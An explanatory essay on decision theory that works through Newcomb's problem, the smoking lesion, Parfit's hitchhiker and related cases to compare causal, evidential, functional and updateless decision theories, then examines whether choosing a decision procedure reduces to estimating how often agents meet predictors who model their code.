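# Choosing a decision procedure when others can predict you from your source code

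## Newcomb's problem and the two questions it raises

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose among its options, given what it believes and wants. Most of the subject deals with choices whose results depend on chance or on facts the agent doesn't know, such as whether to insure a house. A smaller branch deals with choices that someone else has already predicted. The predictor might be a psychologist, or a machine with a copy of the agent's program, and how well the agent does depends partly on the prediction. Philosophers have argued for more than fifty years about how to choose in such cases. One proposal for settling the argument is to find out how often agents meet each kind of predictor and how much is at stake when they do, then use those numbers to determine which theory is right.

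Nearly everyone in the dispute uses expected utility, which is the average value of an act's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. Passing is worth 5 to her if she hasn't studied and 1 if she has; failing is worth −2 if she hasn't studied and −8 if she has. She should study, because studying raises her chance of passing from 20% to 90%, which gives it an expected utility of 0.1, compared with −0.6 for not studying. Whichever result she gets, she would rather have skipped the work, but that doesn't justify skipping it, because the result depends on whether she studies.

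The theories differ on which kind of dependence matters. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act that would be the best news to learn she had performed, so she counts everything her act is a sign of. Under causal decision theory (CDT), she chooses the act whose effects are best in expectation and gives no weight to correlations that her act does nothing to produce. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* contrasts auspicious acts with efficacious ones. The two theories agree in the student's case, as in most of ordinary life, because studying is a sign of passing only because it helps her pass.

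### The two boxes

The physicist William Newcomb devised a problem on which the theories disagree, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) present this version in *Functional Decision Theory*. An agent stands in front of two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only B. Earlier, a predictor who is right 99% of the time forecast her choice. The predictor put $1,000,000 in B if she was expected to take only B, and otherwise left B empty. The predictor has since gone away, and the agent knows all of this.

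| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take only B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let a dollar count as one unit of utility. A follower of EDT asks what each choice would tell her about box B. If she takes only B, there is a 99% chance that the million is there:

0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

If she takes both, there is a 1% chance:

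0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So she takes one box, which comes out far ahead. At these stakes, the two sums would be equal if the predictor were right 50.05% of the time, so she would make the same choice even if the predictor were only slightly more accurate than a coin toss.

A follower of CDT reasons that the predictor has left, so nothing she does now will change the probability *p* that B is full. Taking only B is worth *p* × $1,000,000. Taking both is worth *p* × $1,001,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000, which simplifies to *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is better by $1,000 for every value of *p*, so she doesn't need to estimate it.

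An example that Schwarz's textbook traces back to Nozick shows the force of this argument. Suppose a friend helped to prepare the boxes and has agreed to signal which choice would leave you better off. She will signal "both" whether B is empty or full. You therefore know her advice before she gives it, and it seems odd to refuse advice from someone who wants you to be rich and can see what is in the boxes.

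Readers of *Scientific American*, by contrast, favored taking only B. After Martin Gardner described the problem in his column there, readers sent more than 650 pages of letters, and Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974) printed Nozick's account of them. Of the first 148 correspondents who tried to resolve the paradox, 89 would take only B and 37 would take both. Most of the rest thought the story impossible or inconsistent, though five proposed some form of cheating. Nozick also noticed that many one-boxers wrongly assumed that anyone who takes both boxes must be hoping to outwit the predictor. A two-boxer expects to find B empty and still thinks that taking both is right.

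This is why pointing at the winnings doesn't end the argument. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), Lewis grants that one-boxers have their millions while two-boxers like himself have their thousands. He answers that two-boxers never had a choice about the million, because the predictor had already reserved it for people who would choose irrationally. Lewis wanted one-boxers to agree at least that a good enough predictor can reward any sort of irrationality, but he found that he couldn't make them. If a predictor announces that he will reward whichever choice is irrational by the standards of EDT, the announcement makes that choice excellent news and therefore rational by those same standards, so the story contradicts itself. A one-boxer can therefore consistently believe that nobody gets rich by a foreseeable reward for irrationality, and Lewis called the result a standoff.

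### The smoking lesion

The smoking lesion problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from the philosopher Brian Skyrms, makes it harder to adopt EDT just because it gets the million in Newcomb's problem. In an imaginary world, smoking is harmless, but an arterial lesion makes people love smoking and also causes a fatal lung cancer in 99% of those who have it. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time. An agent who can't tell whether she has the lesion is deciding whether to smoke. Smoking is worth $1,000 to her, and avoiding the cancer is worth $1,000,000.

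To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that everyone with the lesion smokes and nobody else does. Then refraining would be evidence of a 99% chance of escaping cancer, worth $990,000, and smoking would be evidence of a 1% chance, worth $10,000 plus the $1,000 of pleasure. These are the same figures as before, and a follower of EDT gives up smoking for the same reason she took one box. A follower of CDT smokes, because her choice doesn't affect her chance of cancer.

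Many readers switch sides here, because it seems silly to give up a harmless pleasure to avoid learning that one is ill. Nozick had made the point with a man who doesn't know which of two men is his father. One of them died young of an inherited disease, and the gene for it also brings a scholarly temperament. The man would prefer to be an academic, but he becomes a baseball player because that would be a sign that he lacks the gene. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild", and surely it is. But he was more careful than some later writers not to assume that a clear case by itself settles a similar but less clear one. Whatever makes the second case less clear may also be a reason to decide it differently.

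Defenders of EDT answer the medical cases with the tickle defence. The lesion presumably works by producing a craving, which the agent can notice. Once she has taken the craving into account, smoking tells her nothing more about her arteries, so EDT permits it. This is a fairly good reply for realistic smokers. However, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the refinements that let a follower of EDT smoke also lead her to take both boxes. EDT therefore still doesn't support the combination many people find natural, which is to take one box and smoke.

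Allan Gibbard and William Harper, two of the founders of CDT, argued that no rational agent could consistently take one box and also choose to smoke. In both problems, something in the past has settled whether the agent gets the million, and she is now choosing whether to accept a sure thousand. Yudkowsky and Soares disagree, and they designed functional decision theory (FDT) partly to give both answers. In FDT, an agent chooses the output of her decision procedure that has the best results, counting everything that depends on that output. They first argue that the two problems differ even by causal standards. Suppose a follower of CDT is offered two binding contracts, one to take a single box, signed before the predictor makes her forecast, and one to give up smoking, signed before any cancer spreads. She will sign the first because it changes what the predictor will find, but refuse the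 second because it does not change the condition of her arteries. A two-boxer can accept this and reply that the difference disappears once the predictor has made her forecast, and that the agent in Newcomb's problem has to choose after that point.

### Code and traits

Unlike a lesion, Newcomb's predictor models the agent and reasons about what she will do. This difference reflects two ways of forecasting a choice. A *code-based prediction* is made by running, simulating or reasoning about the agent's own decision procedure, meaning the method or program the agent uses to choose. If the agent is a computer program, the predictor can take a copy, feed it a description of the two boxes, and fill box B according to what the copy does. A *trait-based prediction* is made from something that is only correlated with the choice. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William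 MacAskill imagines that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two, and that the predictor knows only where you come from.

People usually describe Newcomb's problem without specifying how the predictor makes its predictions. Nozick suggested imagining the predictor as a graduate student from another planet who measures the subject's brain. The prediction is code-based if the student uses the measurements to work out how that brain will deliberate about the boxes, and trait-based if he just looks for some feature that one-boxers' brains tend to have. Either method could be 99% accurate, and the payoffs would be identical.

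The predictor's method makes no difference to a follower of CDT, because the forecast is in the past either way. To a follower of EDT it matters only through what she learns from her own choice. In MacAskill's example, a Scot who knows that the predictor went by nationality alone learns nothing about box B from her choice, so under EDT she would take both boxes. The example works as a Newcomb problem only if she doesn't know which trait the predictor used, or doesn't know whether she has it. A follower of FDT takes one box if the forecast was based on her decision procedure, and both if it was based on her nationality. MacAskill counts this against FDT. He argues that most ways of predicting people don't involve anything like running their algorithm, and that the original intuition for taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor did it. He may be right about the intuition,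 but if it ignores the predictor's method, it gives no obvious reason to treat Newcomb's problem differently from the smoking case, as most people want to do.

### The act and the procedure

"What should she do?" can be a question about an act, which is what it is rational for her to choose now that she is facing the boxes and the prediction has been made. It can also be a question about a procedure, which is how an agent should be disposed to choose, or what an engineer should build into it, before any predictor examines it. Some of the *Scientific American* correspondents partly noticed this distinction when they wrote that their answer would depend on whether the predictor made his prediction before or after they began to think about the problem.

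The two questions can have different answers without contradiction. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a causal decision theorist may hold that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box, since this will cause a favourable forecast, but that taking one box is still irrational when the time comes, since it forgoes the extra thousand. MacAskill describes the general distinction as one between a criterion of rightness, a standard for judging acts however the agent arrived at them, and a decision procedure. Whether both questions belong to decision theory is disputed.

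The answer to the question about procedures depends on what the world is like. In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), a blog post based on his referee's report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, Schwarz imagines an engineer who wants to build an agent that will do as well as possible over its lifetime. If somebody is out to punish users of FDT, the engineer should build something else. For a world like ours, Schwarz would build a follower of CDT who cares about other people. He doesn't mind that it would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because that situation "practically never arises in worlds like ours". MacAskill says much the same about which theory he would want a child of his to follow. He would hope for EDT or FDT in a world with long-dead predictors and boxes whose contents he didn't know, but for anything except FDT in a world that burned followers of FDT at the stake.

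Remarks like these suggest a stronger view, the *frequency reduction*. On this view, choosing a decision theory only requires estimating how often an agent will meet each kind of predictor and how much will be at stake, and no philosophical question about CDT, EDT and FDT remains after that.

The word "technical" covers two different problems here. In the frequency reduction, the technical work is estimation, the sort of thing an actuary does. The difficulty that Yudkowsky and Soares call "technical rather than philosophical" is about logic. What a decision procedure returns for a given input is a matter of logic, just as 6288 + 1048 is 7336. If an agent's procedure in fact returns "one box", FDT requires the agent to weigh the alternative by asking what would have happened if the same procedure, given the same input, had returned "two boxes". This is as impossible as a different answer to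 the sum. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a satisfactory account of how to reason from such impossible suppositions, and they call this the main drawback of FDT compared with CDT. They take comfort in the fact that mathematicians reason well enough about conjectures that may turn out to be contradictory. Perhaps that comfort is justified, but better statistics won't supply the missing account, because an agent could know precisely how often it meets a predictor holding its code and still have no rule for working out what that predictor would have done if the code had given the other answer.

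## Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares set out FDT by assuming that the agent already knows which things depend on the output of her decision procedure, and they leave open how she found out. They call this relation *subjunctive dependence* and explain it with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, each adding 6288 and 1048. Anyone who sees one display 7336 can be fairly sure that the other does too. No signal passes between them. They agree because both compute the same function on the same inputs. When two physical systems compute the same function, the behavior of each subjunctively depends on that function. An agent and a predictor with an accurate model of her are like the two calculators. A cosmic ray could make a calculator err, and the model could be slightly wrong, but occasional errors weaken the dependence without removing it.

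The displays would match even without the shared history that all calculators on Earth have. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this by moving one calculator to the far side of the universe, where aliens have discovered arithmetic for themselves. They treat causal dependence as a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a scribe in Paris writes down whatever her calculator displays, her note depends on the display both causally and subjunctively, because she would have written something else if the display had been different. Correlation alone doesn't create subjunctive dependence. Suppose the scribe's calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink. If she had bought a green calculator, the one in Tokyo would still have been pink.

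FDT uses subjunctive dependence where CDT uses causation. A follower of FDT imagines her procedure returning a different output, changes everything that subjunctively depends on that output, and holds the rest fixed.

A prediction can depend on an agent's decision procedure even if the predictor never runs a copy of the agent. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) imagine Death looking up people's whereabouts in an appointment book. Death may know nothing about how the agent thinks, but they argue that if the book is reliable, it lists her under Damascus because her procedure returns "stay". They see no such dependence when a predictor goes by eye color alone, even in a population where 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes. So a good track record isn't enough to establish subjunctive dependence, and they acknowledge that FDT needs a more general theory of when a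 prediction depends on the agent's algorithm.

### One formula and three ways to read "if"

All three theories tell the agent to maximize expected utility, and Yudkowsky and Soares write them with a single formula:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*a* ↪ *o*; *x*) × U(*o*)

Here *a* is an act, *x* is everything the agent has observed, *o* is a possible outcome, and U(*o*) is its utility. The hooked arrow stands for "if", so P(*a* ↪ *o*; *x*) is the probability that *o* would happen if the agent did *a* after observing *x*. The sign Σ stands for a sum over all possible outcomes.

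The theories differ only in what they have the agent suppose when she considers an action. The essay *The Entangled Dimensions of Decision Theory* calls this part of a theory the "supposition rule". It specifies what the agent imagines being different, what she holds fixed, and what she lets vary. Two people can agree about every causal and statistical fact in a case and still use different supposition rules.

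Under EDT, the agent conditions on the act:

P(*o* | *a*, *x*)

The vertical bar means "given". She considers only the possibilities in which she has seen *x* and does *a*, and asks how probable *o* is among them. If she is certain that she won't do *a*, no such possibilities remain, and EDT can't evaluate the act.

Under CDT, she intervenes on the act:

P(*o* | do(Act = *a*), *x*)

The "do" operator comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and needs a causal graph, a diagram with arrows running from causes to effects. An agent applies it by setting the variable Act to *a*, cutting any arrows leading into Act, and recalculating only what lies downstream. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difference between conditioning on an act and intervening on it with an agent who can pick up either a $1 bill or a $100 bill. If she conditions on having picked up the $1, she probably had a good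 reason, such as a strange man nearby who is buying $1 bills for $1,000. But if she intervenes on her act and sets it to "take the $1", no strange man appears, and she ends up with $99 less than if she had taken the $100.

Under FDT, she intervenes on the output of her procedure:

P(*o* | do(F(*x*) = *a*))

The variable F(*x*) stands for the output of the agent's decision procedure when it receives the observations *x*. Yudkowsky and Soares write it as FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*), because the procedure also takes the agent's probabilities *P* and her graph *G* as inputs. The graph therefore contains a variable for the output of the procedure that is using it. This self-reference is possible because a program can contain an accurate description of itself, as the logician Stephen Kleene showed in 1938, and because the agent can include a variable for the output without yet knowing its value. The graph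 also needs arrows for logical dependence as well as causal dependence, and nobody yet has a general method for working out where those arrows go.

In the first two formulas, the agent treats the observations *x* as evidence and rules out whatever conflicts with them. In the third, she uses them only to identify which output she is choosing.

### Newcomb's problem on two graphs

Yudkowsky and Soares give the name Carl to an agent who follows the CDT formula exactly, and Fiona to one who follows the FDT formula. Carl's graph for Newcomb's problem has two paths, both starting from his predisposition to take one box or two:

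Predisposition → Act → Payoff

Predisposition → Prediction → Box B → Payoff

To evaluate taking one box, Carl sets Act to "one box" and cuts the arrow from Predisposition to Act. This changes the payoff but not his predisposition or the prediction, so the probability that box B is full stays the same. It also stays the same when he sets Act to "two boxes". The expected payoff is therefore always $1,000 higher for two boxes, and Carl takes both.

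Fiona's graph has the same shape, but it starts from the output of her procedure:

Output → Act → Payoff

Output → Prediction → Box B → Payoff

Fiona sets Output to "one box" and follows both arrows from it. The first leads to her act, so she takes one box. The second leads to the predictor, who expects one box with a probability of 99%. B is therefore full with the same probability, and her expected payoff is $990,000. If she sets Output to "two boxes" instead, B is full with a probability of only 1%, and her expected payoff is $11,000. Fiona therefore takes one box. A follower of EDT gets the same two figures by counting every correlation with her act, whereas Fiona counts only what depends on her procedure's output.

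Yudkowsky and Soares argue that Fiona should leave the extra thousand, even though she can foresee that she will take one box and is therefore already 99% sure that B is full. They reason that to imagine taking both boxes, she has to imagine her procedure returning "two boxes", and then the prediction would probably have been different too. She thinks that changing the act while holding the prediction fixed is like imagining a properly working calculator that displays 3159 for 6288 + 1048. She doesn't believe that her choice sends a signal into the past.

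A two-boxer will reject the comparison and repeat that taking both boxes is better by $1,000 whether B is full or empty. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this argument already depends on CDT's way of imagining a different choice. If the prediction changes along with the choice, switching from one box to two makes the agent worse off. They are right that the two-boxer's argument isn't independent support for CDT. But Fiona's graph depends just as much on FDT's way of imagining a different choice, so it doesn't give a two-boxer a reason to change her mind.

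### The lesion and the letter

In the smoking lesion problem, Carl can reuse his graph from Newcomb's problem, replacing the predisposition with the lesion and the prediction with cancer. Fiona has to draw a different graph, with no arrow from her output to the cancer, because a lesion doesn't compute or represent what her procedure will return.

The details are awkward, since the lesion also makes people love smoking, and an agent's preferences are among the inputs to her procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore describe two versions of the procedure, one for an agent who enjoys smoking and one for an agent who mildly dislikes it. The lesion determines which version controls Fiona's body, and she can't tell which she is running. Let *p* be the probability that she has the lesion, and *q* the probability that the version without it would smoke. In the case where she does enjoy smoking, her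 two suppositions are worth:

Smoke: *p* × ($10,000 + $1,000) + (1 − *p*) × ($990,000 + *q* × $1,000)

Refrain: *p* × $10,000 + (1 − *p*) × ($990,000 + *q* × $1,000)

The $10,000 is the value of a 1% chance of escaping cancer, and the $990,000 is the value of a 99% chance. Her output changes neither value, so she smokes, which is better by *p* × $1,000.

Yudkowsky and Soares call the smoking lesion problem "badly confused" and recommend that philosophers abandon it. The problem requires the agent to be ignorant of her own desires. And if everyone around her followed EDT, nobody would smoke, so the correlation that worries her wouldn't exist.

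They prefer a problem about a blackmail letter. The blog post *UDT1.01* gives a version with convenient numbers. A house has a 1% chance of a termite infestation that would cost $10,000 to treat. An honest predictor finds out whether the house is infested and sends the owner a letter only if exactly one of two things is true: the house is infested, or she will respond by sending $100. For simplicity, suppose the predictor never errs.

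An owner who follows EDT and has the letter in her hand will pay. Given the letter, paying proves that the house is sound, and refusing proves that it isn't, so she compares a loss of $100 with a loss of $10,000. The tickle defence doesn't help her here, because she would pay even with perfect knowledge of her own mind. A follower of CDT refuses, since a payment can't remove termites. Fiona refuses as well, for a slightly different reason. Her output affects whether the letter arrives but has no effect on the termites. If she is an owner who pays, the letter comes whenever the house is sound, and she expects to lose:

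0.99 × $100 + 0.01 × $10,000 = $199

If she refuses, the letter comes only when there are termites, and she expects to lose 0.01 × $10,000 = $100.

The three theories are certain to agree when every correlation between the act and anything else exists because the act causes it. The only exception is the act's correlation with the output of the agent's own procedure, which produces the act. If V is the utility the agent ends up with and E is its expected value, then under this condition:

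E[V | *a*] = E[V | do(Act = *a*)] = E[V | do(F(*x*) = *a*)]

The student deciding whether to study is in this position. The condition fails in Newcomb's problem because the act correlates with the prediction without causing it. The theories can still agree when the condition fails. For example, it also fails with a predictor who is right 50.01% of the time, but at the usual stakes all three theories recommend taking both boxes.

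### Parfit's hitchhiker

So far Fiona has agreed with a follower of EDT about the boxes and with a follower of CDT about smoking and the letter. In a problem from the philosopher Derek Parfit, she disagrees with both. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take her to the city if she will withdraw $1,000 on arrival and hand it over. The driver cannot enforce this, but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Being left to die is as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000.

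Suppose the driver is equally likely to err in either direction. An agent who would pay has a 99% chance of being driven to the city, where she gives up $1,000, and a 1% chance of dying in the desert. Her expected loss is:

0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990

An agent who wouldn't pay has a 99% chance of dying and a 1% chance of a free ride:

0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Yet once she is in the city, she should keep the money according to both older theories. A follower of CDT sees that paying now would only cause her a loss. A follower of EDT already knows that she has survived, so refusing to pay is no longer bad news about the rescue. Both could have foreseen this in the desert, so neither could have honestly promised to pay.

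The same structure appears in a version of Newcomb's problem that Yudkowsky and Soares take from the computer scientist Gary Drescher. Both boxes are now transparent. The predictor fills box B only if she expects the agent, on seeing two full boxes, to leave the $1,000 behind. Here are the payoffs side by side, assuming that an agent who finds B empty takes the $1,000:

| What happens | Hitchhiker | Transparent boxes |
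|---|---|---|
| The driver or predictor helps, and the agent gives up $1,000 | −$1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| The driver or predictor helps, and the agent keeps the $1,000 | $0 | $1,001,000 |
| The driver or predictor doesn't help | −$1,000,000 | $1,000 |

Adding $1,001,000 to each figure in the hitchhiker column gives the other column, and adding a constant to every outcome never changes which choice has the higher expected utility. The two problems are therefore the same. Yet Yudkowsky and Soares point out that some philosophers would pay the driver but take both transparent boxes. They suspect that the vividness of a death in the desert, or a feeling of owing the rescuer something, is affecting people's judgment, which seems likely. But the equivalence doesn't show which intuition to give up. A reader who is sure about taking both boxes could conclude that only gratitude or honesty gives her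 a reason to pay the driver.

Fiona leaves the $1,000 behind even when she can see the million in box B. Her graph has one variable for what her procedure returns when she sees B full and another for what it returns when she sees B empty, and the prediction determines which one controls her body. Because she sees a full box, she intervenes on the first. If it returns "one box", there is a 99% chance that B is full and she gets the million, and a 1% chance that B is empty and she takes the $1,000, for an expected value of $990,010. If it returns "two boxes", there is a 1% chance that she gets $1,001,000 and a 99% chance that she gets $1,000, for an expected value of $11,000.

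This arithmetic includes the chance that box B is empty, although Fiona can see that it is full. The formula Yudkowsky and Soares give for this case includes that observation, but their calculation doesn't condition on it. If it did, Fiona would compare $1,000,000 with $1,001,000 and take both boxes.

They defend this strange feature partly because followers of FDT earn more, and partly because the other theories seem to recommend the same thing in advance. Followers of CDT and EDT would both sign a binding contract to take one box if it were offered before the prediction, and Fiona acts as though she had signed it. A follower of EDT would also pay for a blindfold, because if she couldn't see into box B, she would take only that box, and the predictor would expect this and fill it. Fiona has no reason to pay to avoid seeing the boxes.

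### Choosing a whole policy

Fiona chose what to do on seeing a full box and treated her response to an empty one as a separate question. She could instead choose both at once. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make, and for the transparent boxes there are four:

| If B is full | If B is empty | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Take only B | Take both | $990,010 |
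| Take only B | Take only B | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | $11,000 |
| Take both | Take only B | $10,010 |

Choosing the best row gives Fiona's answer again, but choosing one action at a time doesn't always find the best policy. Suppose a predictor will show an agent either a red card or a blue card and ask her to say "A" or "B". The predictor pays $10 if she would say "A" to red and "B" to blue, $6 if she would say "B" to red and "A" to blue, and nothing otherwise. If she expects to say "A" to blue, her best answer to red is "B", and if she expects to say "B" to red, her best answer to blue is "A". With both expectations, she gets $6 instead of $10.

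Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT that chooses policies, though they think this makes a difference only in problems with several agents. This version is very close to updateless decision theory (UDT), which Dai (2009) proposed in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. Dai asks the reader to imagine being a program with source code S. The program receives a string X, which contains all its memories and sensory data, and must return a string Y. It chooses by working out what would logically follow from S returning Y on input X. Any other program that calls S, or a logically equivalent subroutine, with that input would also receive Y. Dai treats the physical universe as one large program that contains calls to S, and the agent picks the Y that makes the universe run as the agent most prefers.

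Dai's algorithm never discards possibilities that conflict with what it has observed. In counterfactual mugging, a predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it pays her $10,000 if it predicts that she would have handed over the $100 on heads. Suppose the coin lands heads. An agent who follows UDT pays, even though she knows she won't get the $10,000, because she still takes the tails outcome into account. If the predictor is reliable, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950.

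The first version of UDT chose the best output for the input it had received, and so it could get stuck as in the card example. Dai later corrected this by choosing the whole policy first. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the corrected version as:

EU(*f*) = Σ M(*f*, *E*) × U(*E*)

Here *f* is a policy, *E* is a way the world might run, U(*E*) is its utility, and M(*f*, *E*) is the probability of *E* if the agent implements *f*. Before looking at any input, the agent finds the policy with the highest expected utility. It then returns the output that policy assigns to the input it receives. Dai simply assumes that the agent has a "mathematical intuition subroutine" for judging what follows logically from a policy.

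Searching through every policy is also infeasible. *UDT1.01* explains that the work grows double-exponentially with the number of steps. An agent with two possible actions who makes one of two possible observations at each of ten steps has 2^1,023 policies to compare, a number with 308 digits.

### Mechanised causal graphs

In the hitchhiker problem, Fiona differs from Carl in that she changes the output of her procedure and doesn't condition on what she has seen. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) separates these two differences. A mechanised graph has an ordinary variable for each thing that happens, such as the decision D, the prediction P and the utility U, and a second variable for the mechanism behind each one. The mechanism behind D is the agent's decision rule D̃, which amounts to her policy when she has only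 one decision to make. In Newcomb's problem, D̃ affects both D and the predictor's mechanism P̃, P̃ affects P, and D and P both affect U.

All three theories can use this one graph:

- Under EDT, the agent conditions on D. Her decision is evidence about her rule, which is evidence about the prediction.
- Under CDT, she intervenes on D, which cuts the arrow from D̃ and leaves the prediction alone.
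- Under FDT, she intervenes on D̃, and the change reaches U through both D and P.

With transparent boxes, followers of EDT and CDT also condition on P, because they can see what the predictor did. Conditioning on P blocks the path from D̃ through the prediction. In MacDermott and colleagues' definition of FDT, the agent doesn't condition on what she sees, so the path stays open. They call this property "updatelessness". Under their definition, the agent chooses the whole rule, whereas in Yudkowsky and Soares's formula she chooses its output for the observation she has made.

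The graph also shows that the predictor has to predict the agent's rule, or the rule's response to two full boxes. If she tried to predict simply what the agent will do with the transparent boxes, an agent could decide to take one box if B is empty and both if it is full, and the prediction would always be wrong.

The second distinction is between physical and logical causation, and it matters when the agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against a twin with identical source code. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. If changing the agent's rule means physically changing what her own code compiles into, the twin is unaffected. If it means changing what that code compiles into everywhere, the twin changes too. Combining the two distinctions gives six theories:

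| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Two boxes | Two boxes | Defect |
| FDT with updating | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

Updateless CDT takes one box in both of Newcomb's problems using only physical causation, because the predictor's forecast comes after the agent's rule and depends on it. MacDermott and colleagues explain that researchers could, in principle, learn the graph this theory needs by randomly assigning decision rules to similar agents and recording how they do. They know of no such experiment for the logical graph that FDT uses against the twin. They think updateless EDT, which needs only observed correlations, is probably an adequate substitute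 for FDT, because the two seem to disagree only in problems that philosophers doubt are well defined, such as the smoking lesion.

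## The argument that the choice comes down to frequencies

The six theories just compared disagree about predictors and twins, so it is tempting to choose among them by finding out how often an agent meets either. The frequency reduction turns this thought into an argument with four premises:

1. The question to settle is which decision procedure an agent should run.
2. One procedure is better than another if its users obtain more utility.
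3. Rival procedures earn different amounts only where something predicts the agent from her code.
4. What each procedure earns in each situation is a settled fact.

If all four are true, only the frequencies and the stakes remain to be estimated.

This argument is a reconstruction from claims made by different writers, some of whom would reject its conclusion. Soares comes close to the first premise in *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), an email exchange that his employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), edited and published. He explains that he always tends to evaluate CDT as an algorithm, by asking what a machine built to follow the CDT equation exactly would do. *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*, an essay attacking FDT, instead treats decision theories as accounts of which decisions are wise, and regards the programming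 of an AI as a separate matter.

The second premise comes from Yudkowsky and Soares, who measure an agent by the average utility they would expect her to attain if she faced the same dilemma repeatedly. MacAskill agrees with the spirit of this measure but finds it too vague to use. The third premise strengthens the claim in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that followers of FDT outperform followers of CDT and EDT in the presence of accurate predictors. The reduction also requires all three groups to do equally well in all other situations. Yudkowsky and Soares assume something like the fourth premise when they calculate what Carl and Fiona will win. The fourth premise would fail if there were no fact about what would follow if a procedure returned a different output, or about whether a predictor is running the agent's algorithm.

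### A sum over situations

Let *d* be a decision procedure and *s* a kind of situation. The value of running *d* is then:

V(*d*) = Σ f(*s*) × u(*d*, *s*)

Here f(*s*) is the share of the agent's decisions that she makes in situation *s*, and u(*d*, *s*) is the average payoff in *s* to an agent who runs *d*. The stakes are included in u, so a situation with a large prize adds more to the sum.

When an engineer compares two procedures, she can ignore every situation in which they earn the same amount. If the third premise is true, she therefore doesn't need to know how often her agent will insure a house or study for an exam. She only has to estimate how often it will meet predictors who work from its code.

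Suppose an agent will face Newcomb's problem many times and can't tell which of two kinds of predictor has filled the boxes. Code-based predictors are 99% accurate. Trait-based predictors go by something like nationality, which stays the same whatever procedure the agent runs. Against a code-based predictor, one-boxing earns $979,000 more on average than two-boxing ($990,000 compared with $11,000). Against a trait-based predictor, box B is full equally often for one-boxers and two-boxers, so two-boxing earns $1,000 more on average.

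If one in every 980 encounters is with a code-based predictor, the two procedures earn the same on average. In that one encounter, a one-boxer does better than a two-boxer by an average of $979,000. In the other 979, she gives up $1,000 each time, which also comes to $979,000. If code-based predictors are any more common than this, one-boxing earns more.

More generally, let *p* be the accuracy of the code-based predictors, *M* the prize in box B, and *S* the sure amount in box A. The break-even share of code-based predictors is:

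*q* = *S* / ((2*p* − 1) × *M*)

With $1,000 in box A, this gives:

| Accuracy of code-based predictors | Prize in box B | One-boxing wins if their share is above |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | $1,000,000 | 1 in 980 |
| 60% | $1,000,000 | 1 in 200 |
| 51% | $1,000,000 | 1 in 20 |
| 99% | $10,000 | about 1 in 10 |
| 99% | $1,000 | never |

With the usual prize, a rough estimate of the share of code-based predictors is often good enough. Someone who thinks it is 1% and someone who thinks it is 50% will recommend the same procedure. To this extent, reducing the choice to frequencies looks promising.

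### Agents who weigh the frequencies themselves

The example compares two fixed rules, "always take one box" and "always take both". FDT isn't a fixed rule. Fiona has beliefs about what kind of predictor she is facing, and she uses them. Let *q* now be her probability that the predictor is code-based, and let *r* be the probability that a trait-based predictor has filled box B. Her two suppositions are worth:

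One box: *q* × $990,000 + (1 − *q*) × *r* × $1,000,000

Two boxes: *q* × $11,000 + (1 − *q*) × (*r* × $1,000,000 + $1,000)

When Fiona compares the two options, the terms with *r* cancel, so she takes one box if *q* is above 1 in 980 and both if it is below. She applies the frequency test herself when she chooses, and she can use evidence about this particular predictor that the engineer never had. Carl takes both boxes whatever *q* is, even if he has the same beliefs as Fiona.

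So as long as Fiona's probabilities match the true frequencies, she never earns less than Carl from these boxes. When code-based predictors are rarer than 1 in 980, they both do the same thing. When predictors are more common, Fiona earns more, by *q* × $980,000 − $1,000 per encounter. An engineer can therefore choose between the two theories without knowing *q*. This is awkward for the frequency reduction, because in the example that seemed to support it, the frequencies determine which act the agent should choose but not which theory is better.

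The engineer's estimates of the frequencies can still matter, for instance because the agent's own beliefs may be wrong. Suppose Fiona thinks that 1 predictor in 100 is code-based, when the true figure is 1 in 10,000. She will take one box and do worse than Carl by an average of $902 per encounter. An engineer who knew the true figure but couldn't pass it on to her would do better to build an agent that always takes both boxes.

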